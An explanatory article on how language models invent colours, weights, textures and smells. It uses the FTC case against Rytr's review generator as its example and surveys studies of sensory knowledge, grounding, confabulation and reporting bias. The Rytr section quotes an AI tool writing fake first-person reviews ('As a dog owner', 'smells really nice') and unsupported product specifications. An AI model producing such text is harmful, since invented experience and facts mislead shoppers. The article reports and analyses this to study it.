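# How language models invent the physical and sensory properties of things they have not perceived

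## What does it mean for a language model to invent an object's physical properties?

People use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to write product listings, draft reviews and advise shoppers. The text often gives an object a colour, weight, texture or smell that the request neither states nor implies, worded as if it were a known fact.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, gives an example in its 2024 *Complaint* against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing service. A user of Rytr's review generator entered "Gucci GG Canvas Messenger Bag Replica Red 449172" as both the product's name and the review's title. The other settings were language, tone and level of "creativity", none of which describes the bag. The tool generated a review that described the bag as light, with a carrying capacity of 8 litres and a "hard shell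 exterior body material" resistant to scratches and damage.

### The bag, claim by claim

The name does show that the object is a red canvas messenger bag and that it is a replica. A reader can also infer a shoulder strap, because messenger bags generally have one. The strap is a *category-level property*, meaning one typical of a kind of thing, as yellow is typical of lemons. The review's remark that the bag is easy to carry on the shoulder is based partly on this property.

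Capacity, by contrast, is an *item-level property*, meaning that it depends on the particular product and can't be determined from the kind of product alone. Multiplying the outside measurements of genuine Gucci messenger bags gives about 2.3 litres for Farfetch's *GG-canvas messenger bag* (20 by 13 by 9 cm), about 4.9 for one sold at Selfridges, and about 12.5 for What Goes Around Comes Around's *Original GG Supreme Canvas Messenger Large*. Eight litres falls within that range and may be right, but the user supplied no dimensions, and a replica need not match the size of any original. Only a specification for this item or a measurement of it would settle the figure. The model's training data could in principle have included a listing for number 449172, but the FTC offered no evidence either way.

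Weight is specific to the item too, and "lightweight" implies a comparison. Dior lists one of its messenger bags at 615 g and another, the *Medium Saddle Messenger Bag with Flap*, at 900 g. A shopper could use weights like these to judge whether "lightweight" is accurate. The Farfetch and Selfridges pages list no weight, so a model given either page would still have had no basis for the word.

The hard shell contradicts the name the user typed, since canvas is a fabric. Bloomingdale's describes the canvas of a comparable Gucci bag as soft and durable. Scratch resistance is more plausible, because the "canvas" of the Selfridges bag is 60% polyurethane, a plastic. The contradiction doesn't prove that the bag lacks a hard shell, because a seller can mislabel a replica, and somebody would have to handle the bag to be sure.

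Whether the material given to the model supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true of the object. A claim has *source support* if that material, such as a product record, backs it up, and is an *unsupported claim* if it does not. If the bag happened to hold exactly 8 litres, the capacity claim would be true but still unsupported. A claim that repeats a wrong weight from a mistyped product record is false, even though it has full source support. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related distinction that early surveys of the field made between *intrinsic* errors, which contradict the source, and *extrinsic* errors, which add something the source cannot verify. In those terms, the hard shell is an intrinsic error and the 8 litres is an extrinsic one.

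### "Smells really nice"

Another Rytr user gave even less detail, entering only "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the title. The output began "As a dog owner", reported less shedding and a shinier coat, and said the shampoo "smells really nice", although there was no particular product for these claims to be right or wrong about.

The sentence about the smell claims both that the shampoo has a pleasant scent and that the speaker smelled it. The first claim is a fair guess for this kind of product. The second is a *first-person sensory claim*, which no product record can make true because it reports an experience, not a property. The tool had smelled nothing, but a person who had washed a dog with the shampoo and liked the scent could honestly adopt the sentence. Anyone who posted it unread would be vouching for a scent they might never have smelled.

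Reviews are expected to come from someone with first-hand experience, which may be why the tool kept inventing such a person. In another of the FTC's examples, the output begins by claiming that the writer is a roofer who has used the company for over two years. The word "I" is not evidence that there is anyone behind the claim. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, observe that recent models use "I" to refer to their own earlier replies, and caution that this usage implies neither a continuous memory nor subjective awareness.

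### What became of the case

The FTC's account of Rytr consists of allegations. The company settled, and under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 it neither admitted nor denied them. The order barred Rytr from selling any service for generating consumer reviews and had a term of 20 years. The commissioners had approved it by three votes to two.

Both dissenters argued that producing a draft review is different from publishing a false one. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the FTC made no concrete allegation that any draft was false. The majority had alleged that the drafts contained details with "no relation to the user's input", which made the details unsupported, and had inferred that they would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them. Holyoak also argued that the invented shampoo benefits could be useful,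 because an owner who read the line about shedding might recall that the dog's shedding had in fact got worse, and say so. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, added that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had published, and that an honest customer could correct a first draft.

That argument depends on the user being careful, which is hard to imagine for some subscribers in the complaint, given how many reviews they generated. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month. However, the FTC had no proof that the reviews were published.

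The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025 by a vote of two to none, with Ferguson by then its chairman and Rytr consenting, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons. First, the FTC concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Rytr had made no deceptive marketing material itself, its tool had legitimate uses, and the complaint contained no facts showing that the company knew customers were using the reviews to deceive. Nor had the FTC shown a likely injury to consumers that outweighed the benefits. Second, the FTC concluded that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to a presidential executive order and to the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had told the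 FTC to review its past orders.

The commissioners did not dispute that the tool produced the quoted text, so the case provides real examples of invention. It does not show how common such invention is, and the FTC did not name the language model behind the tool.

### One token at a time

How does a program arrive at "8 litres"? Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of stored numbers, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. When someone later uses the model, it calculates

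p(next token | all the tokens so far)

for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls the picking: as de Boer and colleagues explain, low values keep the output close to the most probable tokens, and higher values bring more variety and more risk of error.

In the handbag case, the tokens so far included "Canvas" and "Messenger Bag" from the user, followed by the review's own words about an excellent carrying capacity. Product descriptions often give a number after such words, so a number becomes probable, and then a unit. The topic came from the user's input and the usual patterns of bag descriptions came from training, but a reader can't tell from the finished sentence how each source influenced the wording.

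Each token also becomes input for the next. The review recommended the bag to someone who loves to travel before it mentioned the hard shell. Hard shells are common on suitcases, so the mention of travel may have led to the phrase, although nobody has traced this particular output.

The same calculation produces true sentences when the training text covers a fact well. According to de Boer and colleagues, it has no built-in check on whether a sentence is true. *Abstention*, meaning declining to answer or saying that the available information does not settle the question, is also just a string of tokens. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* connects the rarity of abstention to training objectives that reward fluent answers.

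### Two meanings of "grounding"

People who write about these errors often say that the model lacks "grounding", and they can mean quite different things by it.

In cognitive science, grounding concerns how symbols get their meaning. Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recounts that he drew on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, looks up each character that comes in and finds a character to send out. The answers may look perfect to an observer, but the person still knows no Chinese, because every symbol has led only to another symbol. The person lacks *perceptual grounding*, the link between words and sensory data about the things they name. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*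 (2023) defines it as mapping patterns of expressions to perceptions of the world. Not every researcher requires perception. *Grounded and Well-rounded* (2023) discusses a 2018 proposal by Tiedemann that requires only representations that can resolve ambiguities within language.

Engineers also use "grounding" to mean tying an answer to documents, which is the same as source support. One article by De Boer and colleagues uses the word in both this sense and the sensory one. It describes speech-recognition software that has no "sensory grounding", and later says that *retrieval*, the fetching of documents or records into a model's input, strengthens grounding.

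Confusing source support with perceptual grounding matters because a model can have either one without the other. A model trained only on text, with Dior's page in its input, has full source support for saying the bag weighs 615 g, even though it has never perceived a bag. A model that can recognise red canvas in a photograph has some perceptual grounding but no support for that weight.

### Hallucination or confabulation

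*Hallucination* is the broader technical term for model output that is false or that its source does not support. The word comes from psychiatry, and some psychiatrists object to its use for language models. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. This objection is particularly strong for physical properties, because a model that writes "smells really nice" has not misperceived a smell.

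Smith and colleagues recommend *confabulation*, the clinical term for a false memory that a person produces without intending to deceive. They concede that the word is less widely known and less evocative. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the switch would show greater sensitivity towards people with mental disorders, but also calls both words anthropomorphising analogies. De Boer and colleagues favour "confabulation" for text models but limit the likeness to observable behaviour, the filling of gaps with something coherent. A model has no memory of events that could fail in the way a confabulating person's memory does. Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which 40.46% preferred a third term, "fabrication".

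Researchers who use the term "confabulation" define it differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues define it in almost the opposite way, as a confident error that persists through every rephrasing and change of settings. If any variation produces the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, a category that would include the wrong sotorasib answer. *ReFACT* (2025) uses "confabulation" for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual inaccuracies. Confabulation rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared without first comparing the definitions.

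All three definitions require an error, which makes them hard to apply to handbags. Nobody has published the replica's true capacity, so nobody can mark "8 litres" as wrong. For claims about properties, it works better to define a confabulation more broadly, as a fluent, specific statement that fills a gap in what the model has been given or has learned, with no sign that it is a guess. By this definition, "8 litres" is a confabulation even if it is correct, while "Probably around 8 litres, but check the listing" is not, because the wording shows that the figure is a guess.

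### What the model has to go on

The size of the gap depends on the model and on what the user supplies. A *text-only model* is trained on text and receives only text. Its training data includes many descriptions of canvas and shampoo but no sensory data about either.

Most leading models now accept images, and training on pictures may have tied the word "red" to red things. That helps with categories, but when the user types only a product name, the model has no picture of that product. It has no more information about the particular properties of bag 449172 than a text-only model does. Some image-capable models have even described pictures that nobody supplied, an error that researchers call a *mirage*.

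If the user does attach a photograph, the model can check the colour and the strap, and probably the hard shell too. It can estimate capacity if something in the frame gives the scale. It still can't check weight or smell, because no image shows them. A photograph can support a rough guess at weight based on the type of bag, since a small canvas bag is unlikely to weigh five kilograms, but telling 615 g from 900 g takes a specification or a set of scales.

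## What do models trained on text know about how things look, feel, smell and weigh?

Language models learn a lot from text alone about the typical properties of kinds of things. People have written many times that lemons are yellow and that ice is colder than water, so models can reproduce these facts. This general knowledge makes an invented description of a bag or a shampoo sound plausible. Researchers have measured it mostly by comparing models' answers with people's. It varies by sense and by model size, and it shows up more clearly in answers to direct questions than in free writing.

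### Rating 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models rate about 4,442 English words, such as "flower" and "justice". The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine the thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses (the usual five, plus sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body, for example how much they experience "flower" by smelling. The researchers called the seven Glasgow scales they used "non-sensorimotor" and divided the Lancaster scales into sensory and motor ones.

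The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They had to change one question from how far "you" experience a thing to how far "human beings" do, because the model kept replying that it had no biological body. Rytr's tool had written as a dog owner, but it had been asked for a review, not about its own experience.

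Xu and colleagues compared the ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On most of the non-sensorimotor scales, the correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was above 0.5. The sensory and motor correlations were significantly lower. GPT-4, the strongest of the four, reached 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm.

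People also disagree with one another, so a second test used human disagreement as the benchmark. For each scale, the researchers measured how closely one person's ratings matched another's, then checked whether a model's ratings matched individual people's as closely. The table shows the number of combinations of model and scale in which they found no evidence that the model did worse than a person.

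| Type of scale | Combinations tested | Model as close to people as people are to each other | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the two text-only models, did not reach the human benchmark on any sensory or motor scale. Neither did Gemini, although its training had included images. GPT-4 came much closer than the other three on smell and taste. Its agreement with individual people was 0.30 standard deviations below human agreement for smell and 0.05 below for taste. The shortfalls were 2.26 and 2.79 for GPT-3.5, and more than 4 on both senses for PaLM 2 and Gemini.

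A third test compared words on all the senses together. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high on smell, but pasta is more like noodles, which also look and taste similar to it. The researchers treated each word's six sensory ratings as a point in space, measured the distance between every pair of words, and correlated a model's distances with each person's. They did the same for the non-sensorimotor and movement scales. For the GPT models, which were the better ones, similarity to people was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor scales, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for movement. For the Google models it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no significant difference between senses and movement. The overall decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor knowledge therefore combines two different patterns.

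Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement: people seldom describe it in writing, and knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. They had little information about how the company-owned models were trained, so they could not test either explanation directly. The general pattern held after they controlled for how concrete the words were. DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

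The Lancaster questions measure how strongly a sense is involved but not what it detects, and this limit matters for product descriptions. A model can correctly rate "shampoo" as something people smell without having any information about whether a shampoo smells of lavender or tar.

### Colour in the pattern of words

Some of what people perceive can be recovered from how they use words. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues showed this for colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), using BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text-only models that are tiny by current standards.

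The researchers started with 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. They kept the 18 most used names and located each one in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look. Then they put the same colour words into simple sentences about objects, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded each model's numerical representation of each colour word. If text carries information about colour perception, words for similar colours should have similar representations.

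The two sets of similarities were modestly correlated, reaching 0.24 in BERT's best layer. The correlation was larger than chance would produce and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. They also fitted a simple formula to predict a sample's position in colour space from the representations of its names. The formula accounted for up to 78% more of the variation than in a control with randomly reassigned colours, and it fitted warm colours better than cool ones.

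Simple counts of which words appear near each colour term did almost as well with the second method, scoring 0.70 to 0.72. So a good part of the colour structure is present in ordinary word patterns and can be extracted without an elaborate model. The models had learned relations among colour words, such as that violet is closer to purple than to olive. A model could learn all of these relations and still be unable to identify the colour of a given skirt.

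Marjieh and colleagues make a broader claim in the title of a 2024 paper, that large language models "predict human sensory judgments across six modalities", or types of sensation. Xu and colleagues cite the paper among the evidence that learners can form rich concepts from language alone. The claim is consistent with their own results, because a model can predict people's judgments far better than chance and still agree with people less than people agree with one another.

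### Smell, touch and weight in later tests

Newer models do better on the senses than those in the 2023 comparison. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. Each scale began "I relate this word to" and ended with a dimension such as colour or emotion. Five were sensory: colour, visual form, sound, touch, and a single scale for taste and smell.

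The correlation between the model's ratings and people's, averaged over those five scales, was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.85 for GPT-5.4. These models accept images, but Qwen3 8B, which learned only from text, reached 0.81. In some model families, larger models did much better. Llama 3.1 scored 0.73 with 70 billion parameters but −0.16 with 8 billion, which means the smaller model's ratings tended slightly to run opposite to people's.

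Models were still weak on movement. On the one scale about motion, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The words and scales differ from those of Xu and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't be read as a trend, but both indicate that text conveys the senses better than bodily action.

That study rated taste and smell on a single scale, so it can't show how models do on smell alone. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested the senses separately, but only on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.36 for taste and 0.32 for touch, and the correlation for sight was slightly negative. The researchers then *fine-tuned* the model, training it further on the narrow task of predicting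 human ratings. On English words, the correlation rose to 0.83 for touch but only to 0.56 for taste.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the model improved little on taste and smell because people rate most words close to zero on both senses, which leaves little variation to learn from. The gains also depended on the training task. A model trained on Dutch ratings improved on English words too, but one trained on a question-and-answer task barely improved at giving ratings.

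Neither of these studies has a scale for weight, and the Glasgow and Lancaster scales that Xu and colleagues used don't cover it either. An older study, *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), tested weight directly with 654 comparisons between weighed objects, such as whether a hair dryer is heavier than a red Lego brick. The objects ranged from the brick, at about 12 grams, to a drill, at about 1.2 kilograms, and the two in each pair differed by more than a pound (about 450 grams).

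The largest text-only model in the test was OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave it pairs of opposite statements, one that the first object was heavier than the second and one that it was lighter, and counted the statement the model rated more probable as its answer. It was right 50.2% of the time on weight, when guessing would give 50%. It did little better on temperature (59.8%) and hardness (57.3%). But it scored 85.5% at choosing what an object is made of, for example wood or glass for a guitar.

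Li and colleagues attribute the strong result on materials to how often people mention materials and objects together. People write "wooden guitar", but they have little reason to write that a hair dryer outweighs a Lego brick. OPT dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current models, which may well pass this test. The 2026 models' high sensory scores don't show that they would, because those scores don't measure weight. Even a perfect result would not show that a model can describe a product accurately. The two Dior bags in the previous section differ by 285 grams, less than any pair in the test, and whether a bag is "lightweight" depends on differences of that size.

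### Knowing a property and bringing it up

Most of these tests ask the model about a named property. Someone who asks for a product description usually names none, so the model selects which properties to mention. Chlapanis and colleagues tested both situations and found a large difference, which they named the "grounding gap". They use "grounding" to cover emotion and social experience as well as perception.

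For the free-writing test, the researchers repeated two experiments that psychologists had run with people. In the first, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotion, social matters, and plain word association. They then calculated the share of answers in each category for every noun. For each category, they correlated the model's shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

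No model scored higher than 0.37, while the researchers estimate that two large groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models listed too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. Their share of sensory and motor properties was closer to the human share, but they attached those properties to different words than people did. Newer and larger models did not do reliably better. The much older Llama 3.1 70B came first, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. On most measures, the models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. In the second experiment, which used different words and categories, the best model score for abstract words was 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people.

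When the same models gave ratings, their best overall correlation with people's ratings across the 14 scales was 0.76. The paper gives two estimates of the highest correlation a model could reach on this task, about 0.89 and 0.78, so the remaining gap is either moderate or almost nothing. On either estimate, the models are far better at recognising what a word relates to than at mentioning it when people would.

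Two possible flaws in the method had little effect on the scores. A language model sorted the answers, but when the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average score changed by only 0.014. Running a small model 100 times instead of 10 raised its score only from 0.309 to 0.322, so the low scores are not the result of too few attempts.

The main limit of this result is that the 0.37 figure is for abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "availability", rather than things people buy online. The second experiment also included 119 concrete words, for which the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53. This was clearly better than for abstract words but still far from the human figure, which was again above 0.9. The scores also measure which categories of property a model mentions, not whether the properties are true. A model could list only true properties of a handbag and still score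 badly because people would have mentioned other kinds.

This implies that what a model has learned may have limited influence on its free-form descriptions. A good model would very probably answer that canvas is a fabric if asked directly whether it is a hard material, but may still write "hard shell" in an enthusiastic review of a canvas bag. Nobody has tested this explanation on product text with the method of Chlapanis and colleagues, but it fits both their results and the Rytr review. It also suggests that asking the model about each claim in a draft separately could catch errors about that type of object in general, such as a hard canvas bag, though the model still couldn't detect that a capacity of 8 litres was wrong.

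The researchers also examined two small models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and with 12 billion parameters, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features that people can try to interpret. Both models gave poor sensory ratings, but they contained some sensory information that did not show in their answers. The researchers found features whose activity followed the human ratings on every dimension, including the sensory ones. For most dimensions, the best features correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. When the researchers held a sensory feature at a high level in the smaller model, its output of sensory and motor properties rose by 5.3%.

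### What the words "see" and "hear" change

A prompt can bring out some of this information without changing the model's internals. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of photographs and sound recordings. In one condition they asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, in another they asked it to imagine hearing it, and in a third they gave no such cue. The model then wrote a 128-token continuation.

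While a model generates text, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer for each token. The researchers averaged these numbers over the continuation to get a single representation for each caption. They also got a representation of each original photograph from DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and of each recording from BEATs, an audio model. Each model represents information differently, so they compared neighbours instead of the numbers themselves. For each caption, they found the other captions with the most similar representations and counted how many of the corresponding photographs were also neighbours in DINOv2's representations.

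The "see" cue increased the overlap with the vision model and reduced it with the audio model, and the "hear" cue did the reverse. The effect came from the text the model wrote. The cues did not improve the overlap when it was measured only on the model's representation of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. Replacing the sensory words in the continuations with neutral ones reduced the overlap.

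One of the captions describes nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in a pouch of omelette. Without a cue, Qwen3 wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" cue, it wrote about the rice, the omelette and the sauce, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

The continuation also included toppings such as shrimp, chicken or vegetables, none of which are in the caption. They are reasonable in a general description of fried rice, which is how the model worded them, but it had no information about what was on the plate in the photograph. The overlap score would not reveal a mistake here, because a plate of fried rice has roughly the same neighbours with or without shrimp.

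There is a simple reason why the cue can't help with such details. Let *c* be the caption, *s* the cue and *x* some property of the photographed object that the caption leaves open, such as whether the plate has shrimp on it. The researchers put the same cue in front of every caption, whatever the photograph showed, so the cue carries no information about *x*:

p(x | c, s) = p(x | c)

Including the word "see" in the prompt changes the probability that the model will write about shrimp, but not the probability that there is shrimp on the plate. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the model as writing as if it had visual or auditory evidence "that is never actually supplied". They warn that sensory prompts may lead a model to invent perceptual details, which they consider acceptable in creative work but a potential problem where accuracy matters.

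The cue can still help a model make better use of the information it is given. The researchers had an image-capable model write captions for test pictures, then had Qwen3-14B answer yes-or-no questions about the pictures from the captions alone. Telling Qwen3-14B to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1% over 2,334 questions. The cue could do harm when a caption gave less information. For the caption "MOLA map of Suess", which refers to a map of Mars, the "see" cue led the model to speculate about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, while without a cue it correctly explained what MOLA stands for.

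Asking for a "vivid" or "sensory" product description probably works in much the same way. It makes the model more likely to mention texture and scent but adds nothing to the product record, so the model has more opportunities to invent these details.

### People who have never seen colour

People blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. Xu and colleagues cite several studies, including *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), in which people born blind or with very limited vision understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people did. No other sense detects colour, so they must have learned much of this from what others say and worked out more by reasoning. For example, someone who knows what camouflage is for can infer that a soldier's jacket is not bright pink.

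These findings count against the view that a learner must see colours to know anything about them. It would be inconsistent to credit blind people with such knowledge while dismissing the same facts in a language model as empty because it has no eyes. But the two cases differ, because a blind person has touch, hearing, taste, smell and a body that moves, and these senses overlap with sight. Xu and colleagues note that people learn the shapes of objects both by looking at them and by handling them, and that one area of the brain responds to both. A blind person therefore has perceptual grounding for shape, texture and weight, and can connect what others say about colour to things they have held. A text-only model has no such grounding. It also needs far more language than a person does. By one estimate that the researchers cite, a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

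A blind shopper who is handed the replica Gucci bag will know within seconds whether it has a hard shell and roughly how heavy it is. They will have to ask about its colour. A sighted shopper who has only heard the bag's name over the phone knows less about it, despite having seen thousands of bags, because no amount of experience with other bags makes up for the lack of contact with this one.

### From the kind to the item

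The same is true of a model with perfect category-level knowledge, which would know, for every kind of thing *k* and every property *x*, the proportion of things of that kind that have the property, p(x | k). If it knew only an item's kind, its best guess would be the most common value, which would be right as often as that value occurs.

Nearly all ripe lemons are yellow, so a model that describes an unseen one as yellow will almost always be right. But if 30% of messenger bags are black and no other colour is as common, black is the best guess for an unseen bag and is still wrong 70% of the time. Knowing more about messenger bags in general would not improve on this, because the uncertainty comes from how much the bags differ.

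A more detailed product name fits fewer products, but "red canvas messenger bag" still describes many different bags. Even among the genuine Gucci bags in the previous section, the largest holds more than five times as much as the smallest.

The rating studies don't test whether a model has learned how much members of a kind vary. They compare a model's rating of a word with people's ratings of the same word, so a model could score perfectly by learning what is typical of bags without learning how widely bags differ. Variation is at least as important when writing about products, because a writer can infer a property from the kind of product only if that property varies little, and otherwise needs a source. A model that had learned the range could truthfully write that messenger bags like this one hold from about 2 to 13 litres, and ask the seller for the dimensions.

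## Why does text leave out so much of the physical world?

A model trained on text can learn how bananas usually look, or how widely bags vary in size, only from what people have written. Writers leave out most of what they can see because they expect readers to know it already, and they are more likely to mention a colour when it is unusual. *Reporting bias* is the resulting mismatch between how often something is true and how often people write it down.

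### More murder than breathing

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) described the problem when researchers were building collections of general knowledge by automatically extracting statements from text. They usually assumed that a statement found more often was more likely to be true. This works for some facts. Knext, one of the extraction programs, found the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. But it found almost a million statements that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

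Gordon and Van Durme also checked how often certain words appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Even together, "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" appeared only 1.9 million times. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006.

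One proposed reason is the philosopher Paul Grice's *maxim of quantity*, by which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody says "a yellow pencil" without a reason, because listeners assume that pencils are yellow, but people do say "a blue pencil". Another proposed reason is that people write about what interests them. They may mention that someone has brown hair, which is common, but not a scratch on someone's left arm, which is unusual but trivial. The weight of a handbag is probably more like the scratch, because it varies from bag to bag but few writers care enough to state it.

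The effect on word counts is easy to work out. Let p(c | k) be the proportion of things of kind *k* that have colour *c*, and let r(c) be the chance that a writer mentions the colour when it is *c*. Then

share of colour mentions that name c = p(c | k) · r(c) / (the sum of the same product over all colours)

Suppose that 90 of every 100 bananas are yellow and 10 are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 30% of the green ones. That gives 0.9 mentions of yellow for every 3 of green, so 77% of the mentions are of green. Collecting twice as much text of the same kind would double both counts and leave that percentage unchanged.

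### Testing models on bananas and carrots

A language model does more than count words, so it might correct for this bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested three small models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They compared the probabilities the models gave to human actions with how often people do them, according to US statistics. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, word counts were off by 2.94, RoBERTa by 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 by 3.77. The models did better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking, but they exaggerated rare ones, and BERT ranked "killed" as the most probable verb after "The person is".

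Shwartz and Choi also hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences and asked BERT and RoBERTa to fill them in. The best model was right 56.4% of the time, and further training on similar sentences raised this to 70.1%. However, an answer counted as right if it matched Wikipedia, which has the same bias. In the training sentences, green was the colour most often used to describe a banana.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, avoided this problem by asking online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. The researchers sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that come in almost any colour, such as shirts. In Google's collection of digitised books, a colour word came directly before about 20% of mentions of any-colour objects, but only 5.6% of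 mentions of single-colour objects. "Green banana" was over four times as common as "yellow banana".

The researchers then gave GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another small text-only model, sentences such as "Most bananas are", with the colour missing. The models' rankings of the colours had a correlation of about 0.63 with the book counts, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings. This is good evidence that these models had absorbed the bias. Paik and colleagues also argue that the bias affects single-colour objects most, but the support for this is weaker, because the correlation with people's ratings was only slightly lower for those objects (0.40) than for any-colour ones (0.43) and varied widely from object to object.

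A year later, much larger models gave a different result. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the same colour test on several text-only models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The table shows how often each source gave the right colour for the single-colour objects.

| Source of the answer | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
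|---|---|---|
| Google Books word counts | 43.9% | – |
| RoBERTa | 42.9% | – |
| GPT-2 | 40.4% | – |
| GPT-3, largest version | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, largest version | 53.0% | 80.8% |

The older models even had an advantage, because Paik and colleagues used the best of several phrasings for each object, while Liu and colleagues used one phrasing throughout.

When the prompt included five examples, the largest models' rankings of all the colours were closer to people's ratings than to the book counts, but the reverse was true when it included none. The models seem to have learned the typical colours, but needed a prompt that made clear what sort of answer to give.

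Although text mostly mentions green bananas, language models may learn that bananas are yellow from indirect clues. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that writers often imply what is normal without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils are not always blue. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn from longer passages, or may learn how people use words such as "most", but they could not check this against the models' training text.

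Published repeats of the colour test on the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Those models are far more capable than GPT-3 and would very probably pass the test. They could still show a bias in free writing, where the prompt has no word like "most" to point them towards the typical case.

### What more text could add

People rarely write down the typical colours of things. A larger model can recover some of them without any more text. Liu and colleagues note that models of different sizes within one family generally share the same training data, so the larger PaLM was mostly making better use of text that the smaller one was also trained on.

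New text helps with such facts if its writers deliberately include what people normally leave out. Picture captions, for example, seldom mention what is absent from a scene or what happens before or after it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) asked people to caption 100 photographs. When people followed the instructions from an existing caption collection, 2% of the captions said that something was absent and 2% mentioned what happened before or after. When the instructions asked for both, the figures were 52% and 44%. Requiring longer captions didn't have this effect, because people wrote more of what they would have written anyway. Captions written by a language model had similar omissions, so large amounts of synthetic text would not solve the problem by themselves.

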